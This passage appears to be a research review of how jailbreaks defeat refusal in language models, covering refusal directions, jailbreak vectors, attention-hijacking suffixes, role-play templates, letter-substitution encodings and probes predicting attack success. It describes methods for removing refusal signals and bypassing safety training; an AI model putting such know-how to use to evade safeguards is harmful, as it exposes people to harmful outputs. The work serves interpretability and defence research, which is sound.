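The premise that harm is the main reason for refusing a plain request is also plausible. It is reasonable to suppose, too, that a request keeps its meaning when an attack leaves every word of it in place. On that view, a ratio of 1 describes the attack fairly, but it isn't a finding of the experiment.

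Work on hidden states, however, gives a reason to doubt the link between refusal and harm. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the model could reply only "No" or "Certainly", and in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should push toward opposite replies. Steering along the harmfulness direction elicited "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction did not. The two signals can therefore differ, though they might still respond to the same changes in a plain harmful prompt, where harm could be the main cause of refusal. Sensitivity to refusal can't be assumed to measure sensitivity to harm without a test.

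Chen and colleagues list several such tests as future work. One is to build U independently, for instance from probes that don't depend on the pair or from sparse features (patterns in hidden states that are active for only a few inputs). The key difference is that the new U can be nonzero at the placeholders. In the toy example, suppose a harmfulness probe had the input gradient (0.8, 0.6), so that the added word also affected how harmful the request seemed. RED would then be (−0.312, 0.416), and the ratio for the change (0, 3) would fall from 1 to 0.38, even though the model and the jailbreak are the same. Researchers would still need to compare the result with random choices of U, since these also give ratios near 1 in a large space.

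They also propose comparing successful jailbreaks with failed attempts and harmless changes to the prompt. Repeating the present analysis on failures would achieve little, because a failed suffix also has a ratio of 1 and positive movement along its own Y. Researchers would have to fix Y in advance, using other prompts, and apply it to every attempt. They could then test whether successful attempts start from a larger RED than failed ones, or stay closer to its starting direction. Harmless additions of the same length, such as an irrelevant paragraph, would show how much of the effect comes from adding any text.

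The last test listed is to suppress RED or particular sources of it. Comparing the result with that of removing an equally large random direction would show whether any effect on jailbreaks was specific to RED.

The list of controls lacks a test of the padding alone, which would take little compute. Researchers could run each padded harmful prompt without any jailbreak text and check that the model still refuses. If it answers, the placeholders have already changed its behaviour, and an early success along the path is weak evidence about the jailbreak. They could also move the placeholders to random positions, replace the zeros with the embedding of a neutral token, and pad harmless prompts in the same way. A RED that was just as large in harmless prompts, or that shrank sharply when the zeros were replaced, would suggest that the padding was its main source.

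## Evidence that different jailbreaks weaken the same internal signals

Chen and colleagues build their measurements from the finished jailbreak, so it is hard to tell whether the refusal-escape directions were there beforehand. Studies of hidden states can avoid this problem by using ordinary harmful and harmless requests to find a direction that matters for refusal, then checking how jailbreaks affect it.

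### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. If the harmful average were (3, 1) and the harmless average (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 would give the refusal direction (1, 0).

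A real model gives one such difference at every layer for each token that the chat format adds after the request. Arditi and colleagues tested them all on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while otherwise changing the model's behaviour very little.

They then removed this direction from the hidden states of every token at every layer, by subtracting each state's projection onto it. The models had refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. Adding the difference at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests, including one about the physical benefits of yoga.

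The removal did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about misinformation and stereotypes resemble the ones that models refuse.

However, removing the direction was not always enough to get an answer. In a separate test with 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 70B complied with 63% of them when it had no system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before the user's text), but with only 4% when it had its default one. Qwen 14B complied with 75% without a system prompt and 84% with its default one. Llama 2 may therefore have some other way to refuse that the system prompt activates.

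These results support two of the four claims implied by "already present", but only for direct edits to hidden states. First, it is possible to escape refusal at the plain harmful request, because refusal there already depends on this direction. Second, in many of the models, escaping refusal this way is enough to produce an answer.

### What an optimised suffix does to the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested whether a real jailbreak affects the refusal direction. They found an optimised suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B and added it to 128 harmful requests that the model refuses. For comparison, they ran the requests unchanged and with random suffixes of the same length.

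At the last token, the hidden states for harmful requests pointed strongly along the refusal direction, both with no suffix and with a random one. With the optimised suffix, this signal dropped to about the level of harmless requests. The random-suffix control shows that adding text alone is not enough to weaken the signal.

Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request. When the optimised suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. So the suffix disrupts at least part of a mechanism that was already active at the plain request, as we would expect if the jailbreak exploits an existing mechanism. But Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis covers only one suffix and one small model.

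*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports a much larger experiment, with 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the chat-format tokens just before the response in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the attacks consistently failed. They also took 300 failed attacks and replaced the attention output at those tokens with the output from a successful attack on the same request, which made most of them succeed.

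This is strong evidence that suffixes of this type work through one short pathway. It doesn't show that the pathway already provided a way to escape refusal at the request alone, where the model has no suffix to attend to.

Other attacks may also divert attention. *Attention Slipping* (2025) gradually replaces the added text in finished jailbreaks, including ones from AutoDAN, with a filler token, and tracks attention and attack success in four models. It argues that the same dynamics hold across attack types. But attention is probably not the whole explanation. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), skipping the layers that looked most susceptible stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts unaffected, while skipping only the attention part of those layers stopped 61 jailbreaks. These counts include cases where the model's output was merely disrupted.

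### Jailbreak vectors that work across attacks

The 2026 version of Ball and colleagues' study directly compares 26 kinds of jailbreak, using 352 harmful requests and seven models. Most of the analysis concerns four models that are easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

For each kind of jailbreak that worked well, the jailbreak vector is the average difference between the hidden states with and without the jailbreak, over 282 requests. The hidden states were recorded in a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction. The vector therefore describes how that kind of jailbreak typically shifts the hidden state.

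The vectors were fairly similar. Every pair had a positive cosine similarity, and each model's average was between 0.49 and 0.66. Hidden states in these networks tend to lie in a narrow cone, which could make any two vectors look alike, so Ball and colleagues included two controls: the shift from translating the requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models, and a vector for happiness. Both controls were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other.

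They then tested whether one attack's vector could stop another attack from working. For each type of jailbreak, they collected 20 successful examples, excluding requests used to build that type's vector, and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the hidden state of every token. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over the vectors. The third column comes from a later test in which they first removed a harmfulness direction from the vectors.

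| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Vectors without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

The jailbreak vectors stopped nearly all of the jailbreaks. A random vector of the same length, which only adds noise, stopped 20% to 43% of them, sometimes because the model no longer addressed the question. The vector for GCG, whose suffixes are gibberish, stopped every jailbreak it was tried on in Qwen and the two Vicuna models, including attacks written in ordinary language. The Llama 2 result is less certain because it comes from only 37 examples.

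Subtracting the vectors also lowered MMLU scores, by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna models and MPT, by up to 5 in the Llama models, and by 16 in Qwen. Qwen's near-perfect result may therefore be partly due to general disruption of the model. Vectors from Qwen's early or late layers were also much less effective.

Ball and colleagues also added the vectors instead of subtracting them, which broke the models' refusals much more often than adding a random vector did. Like Arditi and colleagues' removal experiment, this supports the claim that a shift in hidden states can be enough to produce an answer. The similarity between vectors bears on a separate question, whether attacks share a route. Because it compares different attacks rather than the start and end of one jailbreak's path, it can't show that a jailbreak keeps using the direction found at the harmful prompt.

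### How much of the shared shift concerns harm

Ball and colleagues suspected that the attacks all affected how the model represents a request's harmfulness in the same way. To measure this, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that kept most of the original words. They took the average difference in hidden states between the two versions as a harmfulness direction. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless questions, so it behaves much like the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues, who note that theirs could represent "harm" or "danger".

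In most of the models, successful jailbreaks had a clearly weaker harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction than plain requests. The drop was much smaller in MPT. But the size of the drop did not predict how well an attack worked. Attacks that asked for a poem caused one of the largest drops, yet they succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack caused a fairly small drop in Qwen and succeeded about 96% of the time.

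The third column of the table gives a more direct test. If the vectors stop jailbreaks by restoring the harmfulness signal, removing the harmfulness direction from them should make them less effective. In Vicuna 13B, 48% of jailbreaks still succeeded after this removal, compared with 2% with the full vectors and 66% with a random vector. In MPT, the removal made almost no difference, so the vectors must stop jailbreaks there in some other way.

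Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressed harmfulness is a central mechanism in almost all the models but not the only one. They add that a single direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm. If so, the reduced vectors could still contain some information about harm, and the test would understate the role of harmfulness.

This conclusion fits poorly with the refusal-escape account, which excludes changes to how harmful the request seems. The two are easier to reconcile if what Ball and colleagues call harmfulness is closer to refusal.

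### The shift toward harmless prompts

If jailbreaks weaken these signals, the hidden states of jailbreak prompts should move toward those of harmless prompts, and successful attempts should move further than failed ones. Lin, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*. They reduced the hidden state of each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to the two numbers that best captured the variation among them. They defined the acceptance direction as the direction from the centre of the harmful prompts to the centre of the harmless ones.

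In Llama 2 7B, the harmful and harmless prompts were well separated. The two numbers accounted for about 50% of the total variation, and 86% of that was variation between the two groups.

Lin and colleagues then located three groups of prompts along the acceptance direction: 100 plain harmful requests, failed attempts to jailbreak them, and successful attempts. They counted off-topic responses as failures, which is stricter than Chen and colleagues' rule. The table gives the average distance to the harmless centre for two attacks, GCG and PAIR. PAIR uses a second language model to write the jailbreak.

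| Model | Plain request | GCG, failed | GCG, successful | PAIR, failed | PAIR, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.0 | 72.6 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 41.7 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.5 | 40.7 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.5 | 39.0 | 31.7 | 15.7 | 17.2 |

The prediction holds for the two Llama models, although in Llama 3 successful attempts are only slightly closer to the harmless centre than failed ones. In Gemma, successful PAIR attempts were further from that centre than failed ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's training, since the model barely separates harmful from harmless prompts.

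Vicuna is a clearer exception, because successful jailbreaks of both kinds were further from the harmless centre than the plain requests they started from. Ball and colleagues, however, found that jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at a middle layer of the same model. The difference in layers might explain the conflict. If so, the shift toward harmless prompts doesn't hold throughout the network.

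Even Llama 2 does not start to answer at a single point along the direction. Failed PAIR attempts, at 37.5, were closer to the harmless centre than successful GCG attempts, at 45.5, so something besides position along the direction must affect whether an attack succeeds. Some of the averages also come from very few successes. PAIR succeeded on only 6 of 100 requests to Llama 2 7B, and AutoDAN, which the study also tested, succeeded on 1 of 100 requests to Llama 3.

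Of the four claims, this evidence is most relevant to the claim that a jailbreak follows a direction present at the start. Lin and colleagues fix the direction before looking at any jailbreak, and they include failed attempts, so an attack can count against the hypothesis. However, they measure only where each prompt ends up, and a prompt can end up near the harmless centre without having followed the acceptance direction.

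### From hidden states back to the input

Chen and colleagues cite both Ball's and Lin's results but call this kind of work "largely phenomenological", because it describes what changes during a jailbreak without explaining what makes the model vulnerable. RED is meant to provide that explanation. But a direction in hidden states is different from a direction in the input, and finding one does not guarantee that the other exists.

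The earlier toy formulas can show why. Let a be the harm in the prompt, b the cues that favour answering, and q the refusal signal in the hidden state, with refusal whenever q is above 1. Models B and C below use the original formula and the version with a threshold, while model A ignores the cues:

- Model A: q = 2a
- Model B: q = 2a − b
- Model C: q = 2a − 3 × max(0, b − 1)

For the plain request, a is 1 and b is 0, so q is 2 and all three models refuse. Removing q from the hidden state makes all three answer, so the removal experiment can't distinguish between the models.

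RED can distinguish model B from models A and C. If Y points toward lower q, the input sensitivity J∗Y at the plain request is (−2, 1) for model B and (−2, 0) for the other two. Removing the harm-related part leaves a RED of (0, 1) for model B and (0, 0) for A and C, so only model B has an escape direction at the plain request.

Successful jailbreaks rule out model A, since no change to b can lower its q, but they don't distinguish B from C. Raising b to 1.6 lowers q to 0.4 in model B and to 0.2 in model C, so both answer, and in both the jailbreak has weakened a refusal signal that already existed. Arditi and colleagues' suffix result is compatible with either model. It shows that the target of the attack was already there, but not that there was a route to it from the plain request.

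Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by defining Y with the refusal direction, which Chen and colleagues' theory allows. The calculation can stop at whichever layer the direction comes from. If U were a separate measure of harm, the resulting RED would not depend on any particular jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues did not check whether successful jailbreaks follow this RED more closely than failed ones, which would be the next step. Even if they do, that would not mean every request has the same weakness, because one direction in the hidden states can correspond to very different changes in the embeddings of two requests.

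*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) also provides some evidence about how close the escapes are. It found that randomly varying a harmful request sometimes turns a refusal into an answer. However, a manual check of one model's responses judged only 14% of those flagged by the main automated judge to be harmful.

### The same end state from different computations

Successful jailbreaks might have similar hidden states simply because the model answers them all, even if each attack arrived there by a different computation.

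Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has three numbers, one for whether the prompt is a story, one for whether it contains gibberish, and one for refusal. The plain request gives (0, 0, 1), a story jailbreak gives (1, 0, 0), and a suffix jailbreak gives (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the plain request from each jailbreak gives the vectors (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, close to what Ball and colleagues found.

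The vectors also transfer between jailbreaks. Subtracting the story vector from the suffix jailbreak gives (−1, 1, 1), which restores the refusal signal to 1. The example doesn't show how either attack lowered that signal. One might have drawn attention away from the request while the other made it look like fiction.

Ball and colleagues' Italian control is inconclusive. The models still refused the translated requests, so the control differs from the jailbreaks in outcome as well as mechanism. It would be better to compare successful and failed attempts at the same kind of jailbreak, or to compare hidden states in layers before the model's refusal or answer is determined.

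If the similarity came only from the shared loss of a harmfulness or refusal signal, removing that signal should eliminate it. In the example, deleting the third number lowers the cosine from 0.5 to 0. But when Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from their real vectors, the similarity fell only a little, so the attacks seem to share more than the loss of this signal. However, a model could represent its decision to answer along several directions, so the remaining similarity might still reflect the attacks' common outcome.

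The work on suffixes gives some reason to think that the earlier steps differ. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* notes that it has been unclear how the known directions disappear. It found that GCG suffixes dominate the last tokens before the response more than 1.5 times as strongly as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. If GCG suffixes and handwritten jailbreaks both weaken refusal, they probably rely on diverting attention to different degrees.

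Different attacks do not all weaken the same signals. *HARC* (2026) reports that a role-play attack lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal while activating refusal, and an attack using code lowered both signals.

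## Evidence that jailbreaks work in different ways

Ball and colleagues stopped one kind of jailbreak with a vector taken from another, which suggests that different attacks have something in common. Results vary much more from attack to attack when researchers try to predict which jailbreaks will succeed or identify what a particular jailbreak changed inside the model.

### Predicting whether an unfamiliar attack will work

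*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* tested 35 attack methods on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 300 harmful prompts. An automated judge counted a response as a success only if it fulfilled the harmful request, which is a stricter rule than Chen and colleagues used. Most attacks rarely worked. The median success rate was between 2% and 10% in four of the models, and 26% in Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

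The researchers then trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model responded. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and compares the total with a threshold. The nonlinear probes were small neural networks, which can also respond to combinations of numbers. On new prompts from attacks included in training, probes that averaged the hidden states over all layers were right more than 80% of the time for Ministral and two Llama models, and at least 70% of the time for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because half of the examples were successes.

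The probes did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. For each of the ten most successful attacks, the researchers trained a probe on the other nine and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than random guessing. A probe that does worse than guessing may be relying on something that accompanied success in the familiar attacks but not in the new one. The exception was Ministral, whose probes were consistently more accurate.

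The paper takes this as evidence that attacks work differently, but the probes could also have failed because they learned to tell the attacks apart. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of two attacks, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time. A probe that detects only which attack was used can predict success with 80% accuracy, but it has no basis for predicting whether a third attack will succeed. This could happen even if all three attacks worked the same way. Balancing successes and failures within each attack would remove this shortcut.

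The probes may also have had too little data. Kumar and Ahuja reused the dataset and found about 1,000 usable jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. A balanced training set would have roughly 2,000 examples, each represented by 4,096 numbers, so even a linear probe could fit many accidental patterns. The researchers who trained the probes acknowledge that universal features might exist that their probes missed.

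They also used the probes to edit hidden states in a middle layer, to see whether the features affect behaviour. With a linear probe, the edit adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state of every token. With a nonlinear probe, it takes repeated small steps

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h

where L measures how far the probe's prediction is from a chosen target and η sets the size of the step. The direction of the edit therefore depends on the hidden state it starts from. The researchers kept only edits that left MMLU scores almost unchanged. Nonlinear probes guided the most effective edits. Pushing toward success nearly doubled the rate at which models complied with harmful requests, and pushing toward failure reduced it by more than a round of safety fine-tuning on the same data did.

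The test prompts for these edits were 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak. So features that distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones also affect whether a model answers a harmful request without one. This fits the claim that jailbreaks exploit existing weaknesses, at least in hidden states, though the paper's main argument is that those weaknesses differ.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

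For each successful jailbreak, Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, searches for a small set of changes to the hidden states that makes the model refuse again. It doesn't assume that attacks share any features.

LOCA first pairs the tokens of the jailbreak with those of the plain request, repeating or skipping some of the request's tokens so that the two token counts match. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes each hidden state as a combination of feature directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

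For every token i and feature direction v, LOCA estimates what would happen if the feature returned to its level in the plain request:

d(i, v) = ⟨∇KL, v⟩ × ⟨h_plain − h_jailbreak, v⟩

KL measures how much the model's probabilities for the first response token differ from those after the plain request. The left-hand factor is the rate at which KL changes along v, and the right-hand factor is the distance to move. If these are −0.5 and 2, KL should fall by about 1. LOCA makes the change with the largest predicted fall, recalculates all the estimates, and repeats.

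The method needed an average of 6 to 8 changes in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In later layers, it needed about 9 changes for Gemma 3 27B, 10 for Qwen3 8B and 12 for Gemma 2 2B. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task routinely failed even after 20 changes. Those methods average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change at once, so they don't account for differences between tokens or for how one change alters the effect of the next.

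These results show that a jailbreak's success can depend on a few features at a few tokens. They don't show how much those features differ between attacks, because Kumar and Ahuja don't compare the sets of changes and they interpret only one jailbreak in detail. That jailbreak, an AutoDAN prompt, told Llama 3.1 8B to act as if it were in a privileged developer mode. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature active after requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed a refusal-related feature and made the request resemble harmless programming work.

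The same jailbreak was harder to explain in layer 3, where LOCA needed five changes. Most involved features with no obvious connection to harm. The last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely.

Another result suggests that LOCA's changes may be less specific to each jailbreak than intended. In Llama, the method worked just as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired the tokens of the two prompts at random. They suggest this is because most tokens of the plain request carry the same safety-related information. If so, LOCA may often restore a general signal instead of reversing what a particular attack did.

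Even if the sets of changes did differ, all the weaknesses could already have existed at the plain request. In the earlier toy formula r = 2h − c₁ − c₂, both cues already weaken refusal there. A jailbreak with h = 1, c₁ = 1.2 and c₂ = 0.3 gives r = 0.5. Returning c₁ to zero raises r to 1.7 and restores refusal, so LOCA would report only the change in c₁. For a jailbreak with c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 1.4, it would report only the change in c₂.

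LOCA also uses the first token to represent the whole response. In 10% of the Llama pairs, the plain request and the jailbreak already led to the same first token, sometimes because the model began with a refusal and then complied. When Kumar and Ahuja checked complete responses for 50 Llama jailbreaks, LOCA still restored refusal more often than the earlier methods.

### Recognising harm without refusing

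Zhao and colleagues found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Part of it comes from harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the hidden states mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused.

The chat-format tokens between these two positions seem to matter for refusal. Without them, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B, and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also quite different, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

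Zhao and colleagues then used the harmfulness signal as a detector, which labels a prompt harmful if its hidden states at the last token of the request are closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. Applied to successful jailbreaks, the detector shows how often the model still represents the request as harmful:

| Model | Optimised suffix | Template | Persuasive rewording |
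|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 54% | 75% |

Optimised suffixes almost never hid the harm in a request. Persuasive rewording hid it in a quarter to more than half of the jailbreaks, and templates hid it about half the time in Qwen2 but never in the Llama models. How a jailbreak works therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the attack, and the same kind of attack can work differently for different requests.

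This limits how widely the refusal-escape account can apply, because the account covers only changes that preserve the model's interpretation of the harm. Most of the successful suffixes could meet this condition, but the persuasive prompts that made a request look harmless could not. Chen and colleagues didn't test these prompts, but two of their five attacks also reword the request.

These percentages could be consistent with Ball and colleagues' finding that successful jailbreaks usually weaken the harmfulness signal, if many jailbreaks reduce apparent harm without eliminating it. The detector only checks whether the signal exceeds a threshold. If the signal is 1 for a plain request and 0.3 for its jailbreak, a detector with a threshold of 0 will still label the jailbreak harmful.

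The detector might also label an unusual prompt harmful because of its wording. It correctly labeled most of the harmless requests that the models had refused, so it didn't label everything harmful, but those requests were ordinary questions. A stricter test would put a harmless request inside the same template as the harmful one.

### Where role-play weakens refusal

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and placed both in four role-play templates. Across four models and two collections of requests, refusal rates for harmful requests were 41% to 99% without a template and at most 10% with one, averaged over the four templates.

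To measure how much of the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests survived, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. If D₀ is this difference for plain requests and D₁ is the difference inside a template, the share that survives is

⟨D₁, D₀⟩ / ⟨D₀, D₀⟩

For example, if D₀ is (2, 0) and D₁ is (1.5, 1), the share is 3/4 = 0.75. The share was measured at the request tokens and the chat-format tokens that introduce the response.

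In the later layers of the three models compared, requests that the models stopped refusing kept most of the distinction between harmful and harmless at the request itself (0.75 to 0.80), but little of it at the start of the response (0.09 to 0.14). The harmful and harmless requests were in the same template, so the template's unusual wording can't explain the distinction at the request.

When a model kept refusing despite the role-play, 0.26 to 0.30 of the distinction remained at the start of the response. This is more than remained in the successful jailbreaks, but the model refused even though most of the distinction was gone, so refusal must also depend on something else.

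In the Llama and Qwen models, only the plain requests came with a system prompt, so its absence from the role-play prompts could explain some of the change. Gemma 2 9B had no system prompt in either case and showed the same pattern, with 0.80 surviving at the request and 0.11 at the start of the response.

Adding back the missing part of the distinction at the start of the response restored refusal in up to 100% of the requests that role-play had made the models answer. Removing the distinction at the same point made models stop refusing up to 97% of the plain versions of these requests. Chowdhury and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they used the same requests to construct and test the edits. But the results suggest that role-play weakens a signal that refusal of the plain request already depends on.

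### The parts of a role-play prompt

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each template into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the response format, then tested all eight combinations. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38 percentage points on average, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 54 points. The scenario and the closing instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present. Adding the persona to both raised the rate by another 12 points.

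This could be the intermediate case described earlier, in which familiar components interact in an unfamiliar way, or the components' internal effects could simply add up until the model no longer refuses. Suppose the refusal score starts at 2, the model refuses above 1, and the scenario and the closing instructions each subtract 0.7. Either part alone leaves a score of 1.3, so the model still refuses, but together they lower it to 0.6 and the model answers. Measuring the refusal signal for each combination would help distinguish the two explanations.

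The scenario and the closing instructions also seem to act through different components. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues took the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 from a run without the scenario and put them into a run with it. This lowered the rate of harmful answers by 56 points on requests they had not used to choose the heads. For the closing instructions, replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 in the same way had the largest effect, lowering the rate by 33 points, and replacing three heads in layer 12 lowered it by 30. Random groups of heads of the same size did not have these effects.

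Even a single jailbreak can rely on several parts of the network. The reverse replacements had weaker effects. Putting the scenario heads' outputs into a prompt without the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 21 points, and doing the same with the layer 12 heads for the closing instructions raised it by only 1 point. These components appear to contribute to the jailbreak without being enough to cause it.

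These experiments also don't identify a route from one component to the next. If the MLP in layer 10 worked through the heads in layer 12, holding those heads at their original outputs should have reduced the effect of replacing the MLP, but it made no difference. Chowdhury and colleagues also suspected that the scenario heads distinguish between carrying out an activity and analysing it, but replacements between two wordings of the analysis instruction changed the responses too.

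It is still unknown whether these components were already active at the plain request, because both prompts in the scenario experiment contained the closing instructions. Disabling the same heads on the plain request would test this.

### Several directions for refusal

A model could have several weaknesses because refusal depends on more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for these directions. Their method starts with a random direction and adjusts it until adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. The method also penalises directions whose removal changes responses to harmless requests.

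Removing the new directions did less collateral damage than removing the one computed by subtracting averages. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the new direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 56.7, while removing the difference of averages lowered it to 52.8.

They then searched for cones, which are whole regions of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions that uses no negative weights. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone also contains (0.6, 0.8). A model with such a cone has infinitely many refusal directions, so finding one that works doesn't mean it is the only one.

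Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for independent directions. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. For example, if a later layer adds the first number of the hidden state to the second, removing the first number early on also changes the second. They therefore required that removing one direction leave the model's representation of the other unchanged throughout the network, and they still found several directions that control refusal.

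Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, argue that refusal directions need not be perpendicular. They fitted a self-organising map, a grid of points arranged to cover a cloud of data, to the hidden states of 4,000 harmful prompts. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless prompts from each of the map's 16 points to get 16 candidate directions, then searched for the combination of two to seven whose removal produced the most harmful answers.

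Piras and colleagues found that removing several directions worked better than removing one in all eight models they tested. The improvement over the usual single direction ranged from 6 percentage points in Qwen2.5 3B to 73 in Llama 3 8B, where the rate of harmful answers rose from 15% to 88%. In Llama 2 7B, the rate was 7.5% after removing two directions and 59% after removing seven. Many of the directions were moderately or strongly aligned with one another, so Piras and colleagues suggest that they represent facets of one concept. Part of the improvement may come from the search for which directions to remove, which tried up to 512 combinations on a separate set of prompts.

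These results weaken the claim that a single direction controls refusal. They are still compatible with the claim that jailbreaks exploit existing weaknesses, because the researchers found the directions using ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. If removing any of several directions weakens refusal of a plain harmful request, there are more ways to escape refusal at that input, at least by editing hidden states. The results don't show whether different jailbreaks use different directions, or whether rewording a request can exploit them.

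Chen and colleagues use a separate Y for each pair of prompts, so two attacks could have equally high signed ratios while moving the model in different directions.

### Requests in code

Encoded requests are harder to explain with the refusal-escape account. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* tested whether models still behave safely when a fixed rule replaces each letter with another. The researchers first taught models to work with the encoded text through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. They then compared the models' responses to ordinary tasks and harmful requests in plain and encoded form, using 100 examples from each collection.

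After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B did about as well or better on encoded questions in three standard tests, but it gave unsafe responses to 68% of harmful requests in code, compared with 4% in plain text. GPT-4.1 mini also kept most of its ability, but its rate of unsafe responses was 74% in code, compared with 13% in plain text. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini had solved none of the encoded tasks and given no unsafe responses in code, so it had seemed safe because it couldn't use the code.

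Some of the increase could come from the fine-tuning data, which included a controlled proportion of encoded harmful examples. However, the researchers report that the pattern can appear with harmless examples alone. It also appeared in models that learned the code only from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. In these models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 2% to 43% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

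The model must recover enough of the request's meaning to answer it, but it may do so too late to refuse. The harmfulness signal might be weak at first and rise only as the model works through the request, after it has started to comply. A human reader would see the same harmful meaning, but the jailbreak would work by weakening the model's harmfulness signal, so it would not count as using a refusal-escape direction.

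Alternatively, the model may recognise the harm in time but not have learned to refuse requests in that form. The encoding experiments measured only responses, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by tracking a harmfulness direction through the layers, both before and during the response. They would first need to check that the direction works for encoded text, since a probe trained on plain English might miss harm that the model represents differently.

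The straight path in Chen and colleagues' method would also be hard to interpret for jailbreaks that encode the request. The alignment would mostly pair unrelated fragments, so the path would be much less likely to preserve the harmful meaning than when a template surrounds an unchanged request. Their experiments did not test this, because none of the five attacks relied mainly on encoding.

### Why a repair can transfer when a prediction does not

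Differences between models may partly explain the disagreement between the shared vectors and the failed probes. Ball and colleagues did most of their analysis on models that are easy to jailbreak. In the probe study, predictions also transferred best in Ministral, the model that was easiest to jailbreak. Safety training might remove the weaknesses that many attacks share and leave more specialised ones. But Ministral also produced more successful jailbreaks to train the probes on, and the larger sample alone could have improved them.

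The two studies also differ in what a shared signal must do. A probe must separate successes from failures within a new attack, whereas a repair only has to push successful jailbreaks back into refusal. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for whether the prompt is a story and one for refusal, and the model refuses when the refusal number is above 0.5. Story jailbreaks give (1, 0) when they succeed and (0, 1) when they fail, so a probe trained on them might predict success whenever the story number is larger than the refusal number.

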